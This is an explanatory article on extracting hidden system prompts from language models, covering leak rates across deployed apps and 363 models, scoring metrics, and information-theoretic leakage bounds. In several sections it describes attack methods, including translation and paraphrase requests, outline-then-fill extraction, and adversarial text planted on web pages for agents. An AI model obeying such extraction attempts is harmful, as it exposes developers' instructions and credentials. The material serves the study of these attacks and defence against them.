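# Prompt extraction from language models: measuring leakage in bits, and the defences

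## System prompts, extraction attacks and how success is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that build products on such a model usually steer it with a system prompt, which is hidden instructions that the developer places in the model's context before the user's message. The context is all the text the model uses to compute its answer. A system prompt may give a chatbot its name and manner, list the software tools it can call, and state which requests it should turn down. Prompt extraction means recovering this hidden text, word for word or in substance, from the model's output. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), by Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito, was an early study of it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common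 software weaknesses, now lists system prompt leakage as one of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

Nothing in the model's architecture keeps the system prompt apart from the rest of the conversation. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, with labels to mark the source of each part. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a response $r_1, \dots, r_T$, for a system prompt $s$ and a query $q$, as

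$$P(r_1,\dots,r_T \mid s,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(r_t \mid s,q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

Every token of the answer therefore depends on the words of the system prompt. The instructions need this dependence to work, but it also lets the model copy them out, since their exact wording is part of the input at each step. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank a system instruction above a conflicting user request. As Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini explain in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the labels are conventions and the ranking is learned behaviour, which can fail under attacks that the training did not anticipate.

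The wording of a system prompt is often most of the product, so a competitor who obtains it can run the same instructions on a similar model and get a close copy of the service. An attacker who learns the prompt's business rules and safety exceptions can see which circumstances unlock a behaviour and then fake them. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use leaked prompt logic to misuse a tool and steal configuration files. Some developers also put credentials in the prompt, such as API keys for paid services, although OWASP warns against it.

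### What the attacker sees and may send

Studies nearly always assume a black-box attacker, who can send messages through the public interface and read the replies but cannot inspect the model's weights. The content of replies varies widely between services. Many return only text. Some also return token probabilities, which the model assigns to possible next tokens and which can shift with the system prompt even when the visible text stays the same. Some show the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which may include pieces of the prompt. Users see the least when the model is an agent that operates a website, a phone or a computer, because the only visible output may be clicks and typed text.

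Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested how much this narrowing weakens an existing attack. They had the model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate fields, then passed on only the final answer. The attack recovered less, with the largest drop in sentence-level semantic similarity.

Studies also differ in how many queries they allow the attacker, so a leak rate measured in one setting does not apply to another. Yang and colleagues set no limit and sent each query ten times, because a model samples its replies and may leak on one try and refuse on the next. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 20 attempts per model. Li and colleagues ended an attack and counted it as a failure once the service detected and refused it.

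An adversarial query is a message written to make the model disclose its prompt. The attacker may ask outright, claim authority, or ask the model to translate or reformat the earlier text. An ordinary query is one that a normal user might send without asking for the prompt. Answers to ordinary queries can still reveal the prompt because they reflect its instructions. Yang and colleagues call reconstructing a prompt from such answers "prompt stealing". They distinguish it from "prompt leaking", which they consider the wider risk because it can also expose sensitive instructions.

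### Scores for a recovered prompt

The strictest score is exact match, which is 1 if the response equals the system prompt and 0 otherwise. Substring match also accepts a response that contains the whole prompt among other text.

ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $k$ words, the true prompt $n$ and the recovered text $m$, then recall is $k/n$ and precision is $k/m$. Studies combine the two differently: *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) takes the smaller one, while *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) uses a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights that mean is

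$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\,(k/n)(k/m)}{k/n+k/m}.$$

Token F1 has the same form but counts shared words regardless of order. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of short word sequences in the recovered text, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the original. It penalises recovered text that is too short.

Two further scores are meant to measure similarity in meaning. Embedding similarity uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful at 0.9 or above. The other score is a language model's judgement of the result. *PSM* (2025) combines a yes-or-no verdict on whether the recovered text contains a paraphrase of the prompt with a ROUGE-L recall test at a threshold of 0.9, and records a leak if either test is positive.

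An invented example shows how much the word-based scores can disagree. Suppose a shop's chatbot has the nine-word system prompt "Refund orders under fifty dollars without asking a manager".

| Recovered text | Same rule? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asking a manager, refund orders under fifty dollars. | Yes | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Purchases below 50 USD: return the money, no supervisor approval needed. | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
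| Never refund orders under fifty dollars without asking a manager. | No, reversed | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The first text uses the same nine words as the original, so its token F1 is 1.0. The longest sequence of words it keeps in the original order is "refund orders under fifty dollars", so its ROUGE-L recall and precision are both five out of nine. The second text states the same rule with no words in common and scores zero on both measures. The third adds one word that reverses the rule, yet its ROUGE-L recall is 1.0. A test based only on ROUGE-L recall above 0.9 would record a leak for the false version but not for the two correct ones.

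Li and colleagues give a similar example from an agent's instructions. A version that tells the agent to refuse every step scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and 59 on BLEU, while a structured rewording that keeps the task scores 27 and 2.5. The problem also occurs outside prompts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge from models, describes a correct paraphrase that scores 0.12 out of 1 on ROUGE-L.

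The right score depends on what the prompt's owner wanted to protect. Exact match suits an API key, which works only if every character is right. It would miss nearly every important leak of a refund policy, because a paraphrase can also reveal the policy.

### How often deployed applications leak

Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sampled across categories and levels of popularity and took their adversarial queries from open-source security communities. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite an older, larger study of OpenAI's platform alone, in which Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable.

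The platforms do not publish these prompts, so the team needed another way to tell real leaks from invented ones. They asked developers who had left contact details to confirm the leaks. For the rest, they required consistent content in at least seven of ten repetitions, and then agreement between two researchers who read the logs separately. This guards against one-off inventions but less well against a model that generates the same plausible but false instructions every time.

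That weakness matters more in *Just Ask*, which reports success on all 41 commercial models it tested. It counted an extraction as successful if the texts obtained from a model by different routes agreed, with a consistency score of 0.7 or more. Zheng and colleagues checked one extraction, from a component of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, against text taken from the product's software package and found a similarity of 0.94. But 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) misidentified their own developer. Consistent answers are some evidence of a real prompt, but they are not enough to prove a 100% success rate.

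Every prompt that leaked in the platform measurement showed the application's task and operating rules. Some also contained workflow details (5.1%), material from a private knowledge base (4.7%) or the developer's personal data (2.9%). Access secrets appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a mapping service. The developer revoked the key after Yang and colleagues disclosed the leak. Alibaba and Baidu classified the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability.

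About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction not to disclose them. This figure alone does not tell us how much such an instruction helps, because the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak remain unknown. It does set a bound, though. Roughly 553 of the leaking applications carried an instruction. Even if all 136 of the others carried one too, about 80% of the applications with an instruction leaked. (The mitigation that the same paper proposes tries to strengthen the model's attention to that instruction.)

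### A planted secret in 363 models

Researchers can verify an extraction when they already know the secret. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues worked through the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one interface. They gave each model a system prompt with a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, then tried to obtain the code. Only an exact reproduction counted as success. The test software masked the code in each reply, so the agent learned only whether it had succeeded.

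On 6 October 2026, the catalogue held 363 models, excluding duplicates. Of these, 296 disclosed the code, 50 did not, and 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio. Of the 346 that could take part, 86% disclosed the code.

The 50 models that kept the code include many of the newest flagships, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. Slightly older models from the same companies disclosed it, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, as did the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5 kept the code while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 disclosed it. After the agent's unattended run stalled, it and the researcher held roughly 2,700 further conversations, which produced only one more disclosure. This shows only that the techniques they tried failed, not that the remaining models can't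 be made to disclose the code.

Most disclosures took a single message, and many followed a request to translate or paraphrase the instructions while keeping the code intact. French accounts for 119 of the 300 successes (a total that includes successes on four models released after the freeze), but this does not show that French is the most effective language, because the agent tried it first and then dropped every model on which it had worked.

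Zoppi Serpa and colleagues counted a model as leaking after one disclosure and did not repeat attempts, so the headline rate does not distinguish a model that leaks once in a hundred tries from one that leaks every time. The code also had no meaning, and a model might guard a string more closely if the prompt called it a patient record or a database password. These choices could make the rate overstate leakage, although exact matching could also understate it by leaving out partial and encoded leaks.

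### Agents, and the case for other metrics

The capture-the-flag study tested bare models with a very short prompt. Commercial prompts can run to thousands of tokens, so Li and colleagues tested how extraction changes with prompt length and complexity. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from a persona of about 100 tokens to production prompts of more than 4,000. Their target was GPT-4o, an older model that also disclosed its code in the capture-the-flag study. The fidelity of an existing attack declined gradually as complexity increased. They then attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers by placing adversarial text on a web page for the agent to read. They compared five earlier methods with their own attack, ExtraHerO, which first recovers an outline of the prompt and then fills in each part over repeated queries.

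Structural keyword matching was added because word overlap had proved misleading. A model lists the important terms in the true prompt, such as identities, operations and constraints, and the score is the percentage of those terms that appear in the recovered text. Another measure, functionality, is how closely a system running on the recovered prompt reproduces the original's answers or actions.

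Which attack scores higher on the chatbot prompts depends on the metric. A simple attack that has the model continue from the presumed opening of its prompt averaged 19.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 16.5 for ExtraHerO. ExtraHerO scored higher on structural keywords (30.9 against 20.0) and on embedding similarity of sentences (75.1 against 60.9). The keyword scores have standard deviations of about 30 points, so results varied widely between prompts.

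The agent results also show a weakness in embedding similarity. The most direct attack recovered no structural keywords from any of the six agents, yet its similarity scores were between 53 and 63 out of 100. An attack that fails completely can therefore score near 0.6 on the usual scale. ExtraHerO scored 78 to 87 on similarity, but its keyword score ranged from 4 for one web agent to 77 for one phone agent.

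The same divergence affects judgements about defences. When Li and colleagues added a protective instruction to the chatbot, ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 49.9 to 14.6, but its similarity score fell only from 81.4 to 72.6. On the first measure the instruction removed most of the leak, and on the second it did rather little. (The undefended keyword score is also well above the 30.9 of the main comparison, so the two tests presumably used different prompts or runs.)

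Their last measure, adversarial utility, is the rise in the success rate of a later attack when the attacker holds the recovered prompt. Prompt injection, in which planted text diverts a model from its task, succeeded 13.3% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.7% with the one ExtraHerO recovered. This measure is closer than text similarity to the harm that owners fear, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the recovered prompt, because the injected instruction was also worded differently in the two conditions. Some of the gain probably came from the new wording, since an earlier method that recovered only 0.3% of the structural keywords still raised the success rate to 40.7%.

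## Measuring leakage in bits

Scores such as ROUGE-L measure only the text that one attack recovered. A better attacker might have learned more from the same replies, and these scores don't show how much more. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, can be used to measure, in bits, how far a response narrows down what the hidden prompt could be, whoever reads it. If all the possibilities are equally likely, ruling out half of them gives one bit of information.

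### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose an attacker knows which system prompts are possible and how likely each one is, but not which of them the developer used. Write $P$ for the unknown prompt and $\Pr(p)$ for the probability that it is the text $p$. The entropy of $P$ is

$$H(P)=-\sum_p \Pr(p)\log_2 \Pr(p).$$

The entropy of $K$ equally likely prompts is $\log_2 K$, so sixteen such prompts have an entropy of 4 bits, and a uniformly random four-digit number has about 13.3. Entropy is lower when some prompts are more likely than others, and it is zero when only one is possible.

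The attacker now sends a query $q$ and reads the response $R$. Each possible response $r$ shifts the probabilities in its own way. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the responses the model might give:

$$H(P\mid R,q)=\sum_r \Pr(r\mid q)\,H(P\mid R=r,\,q).$$

Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

$$I(P;R\mid q)=H(P)-H(P\mid R,q)=H(R\mid q)-H(R\mid P,q).$$

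The right-hand form is often easier to compute. It subtracts the variety that comes from random sampling alone from the total variety of the responses, so a model whose answers vary widely for reasons unrelated to its prompt may leak very little. Mutual information can't exceed $H(P)$, and it is zero only if the model answers $q$ with the same probabilities under every possible prompt.

Some queries draw out more than others, and a defender needs to know the worst of them. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, therefore take the maximum over queries, $\max_q I(P;R\mid q)$. In their framework $R$ covers everything the attacker observes, including visible reasoning and token probabilities, and each extra signal can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged. (Several of the works below use natural logarithms and report nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and the figures here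 are in bits throughout.)

### Two queries that both leak two bits

Mutual information is an average, and queries with the same average can pose very different risks. Suppose a model's prompt is one of sixteen equally likely prompts, sorted into four groups of four, and two queries each leak two bits on average. Query A always makes the model reveal the prompt's group. Query B makes the model return the whole prompt half the time, at random, and refuse otherwise.

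After query A, four prompts remain possible, which leaves 2 of the original 4 bits of uncertainty. After query B, the model returns the prompt half the time and refuses the other half. The attacker is left with 0 bits of uncertainty in the first case and 4 in the second, an average of 2. Both queries therefore leak 2 bits, but an attacker with one guess names the prompt correctly 25% of the time after A and 53% of the time after B. The second figure is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac{17}{32}$, because the attacker always succeeds when the model returns the prompt and succeeds one time in sixteen when it refuses.

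Min-entropy leakage captures this difference. It starts from the attacker's best single guess, before and after the response:

$$V(P)=\max_p \Pr(p),\qquad V(P\mid R,q)=\sum_r \Pr(r\mid q)\,\max_p \Pr(p\mid r,q).$$

The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance of a correct guess rises, $\log_2\big[V(P\mid R,q)/V(P)\big]$. Query A raises that chance by a factor of 4, which is 2 bits, and query B by a factor of 8.5, which is 3.09 bits. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) presents this definition, which it credits to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, alongside the one based on Shannon's entropy.

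Smith's own example has a much wider gap. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats it in general form, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works it through for a secret of 64 random bits. The first program outputs the entire secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs the number 1. The second always outputs nine of the 64 bits. Mutual information is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second, so the second appears to leak slightly more. But an attacker who sees the output can guess the secret with probability at least 1/8 for the first program and $2^{-55}$ for the second. Their min-entropy leakages are 61 and 9 bits. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) describes such examples as the reason Shannon's measures could not tell analysts whether a leak was damaging.

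A chatbot that usually refuses but occasionally recites its whole prompt resembles the all-or-nothing program. Such a chatbot can frequently reveal its full prompt even if it leaks only a modest number of bits per query.

Min-entropy leakage has limitations too, as *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* also warns. Suppose an attacker can ask either whether the prompt is number 7 of the sixteen or whether it is among the first eight. Either answer doubles the chance of a correct guess, from 1/16 to 2/16, so min-entropy leakage is 1 bit in both cases. But the answer about number 7 is nearly always no, so its mutual information is only 0.34 bits, compared with 1 bit for the question about the first eight. An attacker who can ask more questions does far better by halving the remaining candidates each time, since four such questions identify the prompt.

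The right measure depends on what the attacker can do next. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) matches min-entropy leakage to an attacker with one guess, and measures based on guesswork (the number of guesses needed) to an attacker with several. It also describes g-leakage, which uses a gain function to assign a value to each pair of true secret and guess. For system prompts, the function could give full credit for an exact copy and partial credit for a paraphrase. Scores from extraction studies would then fit the same framework.

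Issa and colleagues define a more cautious measure, maximal leakage. It is the largest factor, again as a logarithm, by which the response can improve the chance of guessing any property of the prompt, including properties that the defender never thought of. For a finite set of prompts and responses it equals

$$\log_2\sum_r\max_p \Pr(r\mid p,q).$$

For query A, the sum has four terms of 1, which gives 2 bits. For query B, it has sixteen terms of one half for the prompts and another half for the refusal, a total of 8.5, which gives 3.09 bits. These match the min-entropy values because the prompts are equally likely. Maximal leakage depends on which prompts are possible but not on how likely they are, which helps an owner who doesn't know those probabilities. It is never smaller than mutual information, and Issa and colleagues conclude that mutual information underestimates leakage. That conclusion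 applies to an attacker who wants to guess. But for the question about number 7, maximal leakage is 1 bit, which overstates what a patient attacker gains on average.

### Repeated and adaptive queries

Repeating query A adds no information because the model outputs the same group each time, but repeating query B helps as long as each refusal occurs at random, independently of the others.

| Queries sent | Mutual information | Chance of an exact guess | Min-entropy leakage |
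|---|---|---|---|
| A once | 2 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| A twice | 2 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| B once | 2 bits | 53% | 3.09 bits |
| B twice | 3 bits | 77% | 3.61 bits |
| B three times | 3.5 bits | 88% | 3.82 bits |

The leakage of one query therefore does not determine the leakage of many. When Kaneko and Baldwin extend their theory from a yes-or-no secret to a whole string, they assume that $N$ queries leak exactly $N$ times as much as one. If the attacker fixes the queries in advance and the model samples each reply independently, the sum of the single-query leaks is only an upper bound on the total. The total can be far below that bound, as Query A shows.

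An attacker who chooses each query based on earlier replies can exceed even that ceiling. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely prompts in four groups of 256. One query reveals the group. Each of four other queries works on a single group: the model returns its whole prompt if the prompt belongs to that group and refuses otherwise. If the attacker doesn't know the group, a group-specific query leaks 2.81 bits, the most of any of the five, so the ceiling for two queries is 5.6 bits. But an attacker who first asks for the group and then sends the matching query gets all 10 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin's proof for adaptive attacks relies on a limit of $N$ times the single-query maximum. That limit holds only if the maximum is taken over every probability distribution the attacker might assign to the prompts, as well as over the queries. Information theorists call this larger quantity the channel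 capacity.

### The leakage of one particular prompt

Mutual information describes a population of possible prompts, but a developer usually wants to know how extractable her own fixed prompt is. If $P$ can take only that value, then $H(P)=0$ and the mutual information is zero, even if the model recites the prompt to everyone who asks. The result is zero because the calculation includes no other prompt that the attacker might have had to rule out, so it doesn't show that the prompt is safe.

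One remedy is to keep a population for comparison but look at a single member of it. Pointwise mutual information is the value for one prompt and one response:

$$i(p;r\mid q)=\log_2\frac{\Pr(r\mid p,q)}{\Pr(r\mid q)}=\log_2\frac{\Pr(p\mid r,q)}{\Pr(p)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information compares how likely the response is under this prompt with how likely it is overall. The value is 4 bits when query B returns the prompt and 0 when the model refuses. It is negative when the response makes the true prompt look less likely. Averaging over all prompts and responses gives the mutual information. Averaging over the responses to one prompt gives a leakage figure for that prompt.

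These individual figures can be far apart. In a deterministic version of query B, the model always returns its prompt if the prompt is one of eight exposed texts and always refuses if it is one of eight guarded texts. The refusal rate across the population is still one half. Each exposed prompt now leaks 4 bits, while each guarded prompt leaks 1 bit because the attacker can infer from the refusal that the prompt is among the guarded eight. The mutual information is 2.5 bits, which is not the leakage of any of the sixteen prompts. Repeating the query no longer helps the attacker because the response is always the same.

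In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider give another reason to look at individual cases: attackers may start with wrong beliefs. They propose measuring how accurate the attacker's belief becomes instead of how uncertain it is. Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that a shop's chatbot has been told to refuse all refunds, but its prompt actually allows them. If a reply moves the attacker to even odds, their uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, which a measure of uncertainty would record as a negative leak. But the probability they assign to the true rule rises from 10% to 50%, a pointwise gain of 2.3 bits.

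A pointwise figure still depends on the population of prompts used for comparison. The same refund prompt yields few bits if the attacker already expected a refund policy, and many if the chatbot could have been for anything. The owner can avoid choosing a population by reporting how often a stated attack recovers the prompt within a stated number of tries, although the result applies only to the attacks tested. Researchers can also plant a random secret, as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did with their 16-character codes, so that they know the distribution it came from.

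### What Fano's inequality and data processing guarantee

A number of bits is useful to an owner if it limits what an attacker can achieve. Fano's inequality provides such a limit for exact recovery. In the form that Kaneko and Baldwin state, for $K$ equally likely prompts, the probability that the attacker names the wrong prompt satisfies

$$P_{\text{err}}\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 K},$$

where $I$ is the total information in all the replies. For both query A and query B this gives $1-3/4$, so no method of guessing can succeed more than 75% of the time. The true figures of 25% and 53% respect the limit but lie well below it.

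For a larger secret, Fano's inequality can give a nearly exact limit on the attacker's success rate. If the replies leak a total of 31 bits about a key of 64 random bits, the attacker fails at least half the time. A model that returned the whole key with probability 31/64 and otherwise refused would leak exactly 31 bits, and the attacker would succeed about 48% of the time. A leak of about half the key's entropy can therefore still expose the whole key.

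A related inequality covers any definition of success. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, take it from earlier work on privacy guarantees. Let $s_0$ be the best success rate possible without seeing any reply, and $s$ the higher rate that the attacker reaches with the replies. Then

$$s\log_2\frac{s}{s_0}+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}\;\le\;I.$$

For the sixteen prompts, with $s_0=1/16$ and $I=2$, the attacker's success rate can be at most 71%, a slightly tighter bound than the 75% above. Success can also mean producing a paraphrase that a fixed test accepts, or answering a question about one rule correctly, as long as we can calculate $s_0$.

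A long prompt does little to protect any single rule in it. Suppose an attacker wants to know only whether a prompt contains a certain safety exception, with even odds beforehand. If the replies leak 0.01 bits, the attacker's success rate is at most 56%. If they leak one bit, it can reach 100%, even though one bit is a negligible share of a prompt containing several hundred.

The data processing inequality concerns what happens to a response after the model has produced it. If someone computes $R'$ from $R$ without looking at the prompt again, then

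$$I(P;R'\mid q)\le I(P;R\mid q).$$

Therefore, no decoder, translation or analysis can extract more information about the system prompt than the response contains. Sampled text leaks no more than the token probabilities from which the model drew it. A filter that reads only the response cannot increase leakage, but it may not reduce it either. If the filter also compares the response with the system prompt, the inequality no longer applies to that step, because the decision to block depends directly on the prompt and can reveal new information about it. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani add noise to an internal record and use the inequality to extend a limit on that record's leakage to the words the user sees.

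Any feature of the prompt, such as its refund limit, leaks at most as many bits as the whole prompt. A decoder computes its guess from the response, so the information the guess contains about the secret is a lower bound on the leak. Practical estimates rely heavily on this lower bound.

### Estimates from matched and shuffled pairs

The formulas above require the probability of every response under every prompt, but real text has far too many possible prompts and responses to list. Assuming a moderate 3 bits per token, a short prompt of 100 tokens carries 300 bits, and a production prompt of 4,000 tokens carries 12,000. Researchers therefore estimate mutual information from samples.

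One family of estimators, the variational lower bounds, relies on a neural network called a critic. The critic reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score $f(p,r)$. Training pushes the score up for true pairs, in which the response came from that prompt, and down for shuffled pairs, in which the two have nothing to do with each other. If the critic can tell them apart, the responses must carry information about the prompts. Three estimators turn the scores into a lower bound, here in nats:

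$$\begin{aligned}
\text{MINE:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f]-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}]\\
\text{NWJ:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}]+1\\
\text{InfoNCE:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(p_i,r_i)}}{\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{f(p_i,r_j)}}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

MINE stands for mutual information neural estimator, and NWJ is named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. InfoNCE works on batches of $k$ prompt-response pairs, and its critic has to identify which of the $k$ responses belongs to each prompt. The fraction in its formula cannot exceed $k$, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 k$ bits. A batch of 32 limits the estimate to 5 bits, however much the model leaks, and an estimate of 300 bits would need a batch of at least $2^{300}$ pairs.

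MINE and NWJ have no such fixed ceiling, but they fail on the same prompts. Their second term averages an exponential over shuffled pairs. With a good critic, nearly all of that average comes from the rare shuffled pairs that happen to match as well as true ones. If the responses carry 300 bits about the prompts, such a match has a probability of around $2^{-300}$, so no sample will include one and the computed average will miss nearly all of the true average. Depending on how the training goes, the estimate may settle far below the true value, fluctuate widely or overshoot.

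McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a better formula cannot solve this problem. If a method turns $N$ samples into a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then for $N\ge 50$ its output will, with probability at least 96%, be no more than $2\ln N+5$ nats, or $2\log_2 N+7.2$ bits. A million samples can therefore certify about 47 bits, and certifying 300 bits would take around $10^{44}$ samples. In general, the sample size has to grow exponentially with the mutual information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states.

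The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the secret. Certifying a large leak therefore also certifies that there are many possible secrets, which a sample cannot do. If a researcher collects 1,000 prompts and all of them differ, they may come from an unlimited supply or from a pool of ten million, which has an entropy of only 23 bits. A sample of 1,000 random draws from that pool would contain no repeats about 95% of the time.

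McAllester and Stratos also compared the estimators on artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer. They trained each method for 3,000 steps on 128 samples per step, and tuned its settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to that answer. The table below gives the results, converted from nats to bits. The right-hand column is their own method, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other.

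| True value | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE stops at 7 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 128. MINE and NWJ recover less than half of the largest value, and McAllester and Stratos report that both were so unstable that even these figures overstate how well they perform.

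Kaneko and Baldwin used these three estimators, with batches of 32, in their experiment on how many queries an attack needs. They took the largest of the three values and called the choice conservative, since the maximum of several lower bounds is still a lower bound. This is true of the exact bounds but less safe for noisy estimates, because picking the largest tends to select an estimate that is too high. Their estimates concern a yes-or-no label that records whether the attack succeeded. Such a label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the 5-bit ceiling doesn't limit the estimates, but they don't measure how many bits leaked about the prompt.

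### Estimates from a trained decoder

A different approach works when the researcher knows the entropy of the secret, as with a planted random number. The researcher trains a decoder, a model that reads the response and assigns a probability $Q(p\mid r)$ to each possible secret. Its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 Q(p\mid r)$ for the true secret, measured on cases that the decoder did not see in training. Cross-entropy splits into two parts:

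$$\text{cross-entropy}=H(P\mid R,q)+\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Pr(\cdot\mid r,q)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid r)\big)\right].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the correct ones and is never negative. Cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, and

$$I(P;R\mid q)\;\ge\;H(P)-\text{cross-entropy}.$$

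This bound does not need an exponentially large sample because the researcher supplies $H(P)$ instead of estimating it. Cross-entropy is an average, and McAllester and Stratos show that its sampling error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size. For example, if the decoder's loss on any one secret is at most 20 bits, 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate the cross-entropy to within 0.27 bits with 95% confidence.

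A weak decoder understates the leak by exactly the divergence term. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave models a random two-digit secret, worth 6.64 bits, and trained decoders on the answers to harmless requests. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits, which certifies a leak of about 4.6 bits. Yet the best exact-match rate on the same task was 100%, which implies that all 6.64 bits leaked, or nearly all, since the test sample was limited.

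Underconfidence can explain the difference. A cross-entropy of 2.06 bits over two digits corresponds to a probability of about one half for each correct digit. A decoder that gives the right digit half its probability and spreads the rest over the other nine will pick correctly every time and still have a cross-entropy of about 1 bit per digit. Each figure is the best over many configurations, and the two may come from different decoders, so the comparison is only approximate. It still shows that accuracy is worth reporting alongside cross-entropy. Fano's inequality can convert a high success rate into a separate lower bound on leakage.

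An overconfident decoder underestimates the leakage. Each confident mistake sharply raises its cross-entropy, which can exceed the entropy of the secret and make the bound negative and therefore useless. A decoder that finds nothing is also weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a larger decoder, more training examples or a different query might find a pattern that it missed.

For ordinary prompts, $H(P)$ is unknown. The difference-of-entropies method replaces it with the cross-entropy of a second model that predicts prompts without seeing any response. Because this cross-entropy is also too high, by an unknown amount, the result is no longer a bound in either direction. McAllester and Stratos tried the method on text and estimated 120 bits of mutual information between pairs of related news articles and 55 bits between sentences and their translations. When they shuffled the pairs, so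 that little or no information should remain, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of that size are small compared with 120 bits but would hide a leak of half a bit per query.

### Exact calculation for a list of possible secrets

When the possible secrets are few enough to list, a researcher can do without a trained estimator. For each candidate prompt $p_k$, the researcher runs the model with that prompt in place and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the observed response. This gives $\Pr(r\mid p_k,q)$, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the response:

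$$\Pr(p_k\mid r,q)=\frac{\Pr(p_k)\Pr(r\mid p_k,q)}{\sum_j \Pr(p_j)\Pr(r\mid p_j,q)}.$$

Suppose a chatbot's refund limit is either twenty or fifty dollars, with even odds, and its answer to a customer has probability 0.005 under the lower limit and 0.02 under the higher one. Given that answer, the lower limit has a 20% chance of being the real one and the higher limit 80%. The entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72, so the answer leaked 0.28 bits. Averaging this reduction over many sampled answers estimates the mutual information between the limit and the answer. The method uses no decoder, so the estimate can't come out too low because a decoder was weak. The only error comes from sampling, and it shrinks quickly because the reduction for any single answer is between 0 and 1 bit.

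Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani keep a posterior of this kind over 128 possible secrets while a model generates text, and calculate the leakage from the posterior's entropy. The 7-bit secret is which of 128 overlapping collections of documents the model learned from.

The method needs access to token probabilities for text the researcher supplies, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not. It also needs one run of the model per candidate prompt for every response, which is easy for 128 candidates but impossible for the roughly $2^{300}$ texts that a short prompt might be. A prompt's owner can still write a hundred versions that differ in one sensitive detail and measure exactly how much the responses reveal about that detail. This does not measure leakage from the rest of the prompt, which is identical in every version and so has no entropy in the calculation.

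## Whether mutual information predicts the number of queries an attack needs

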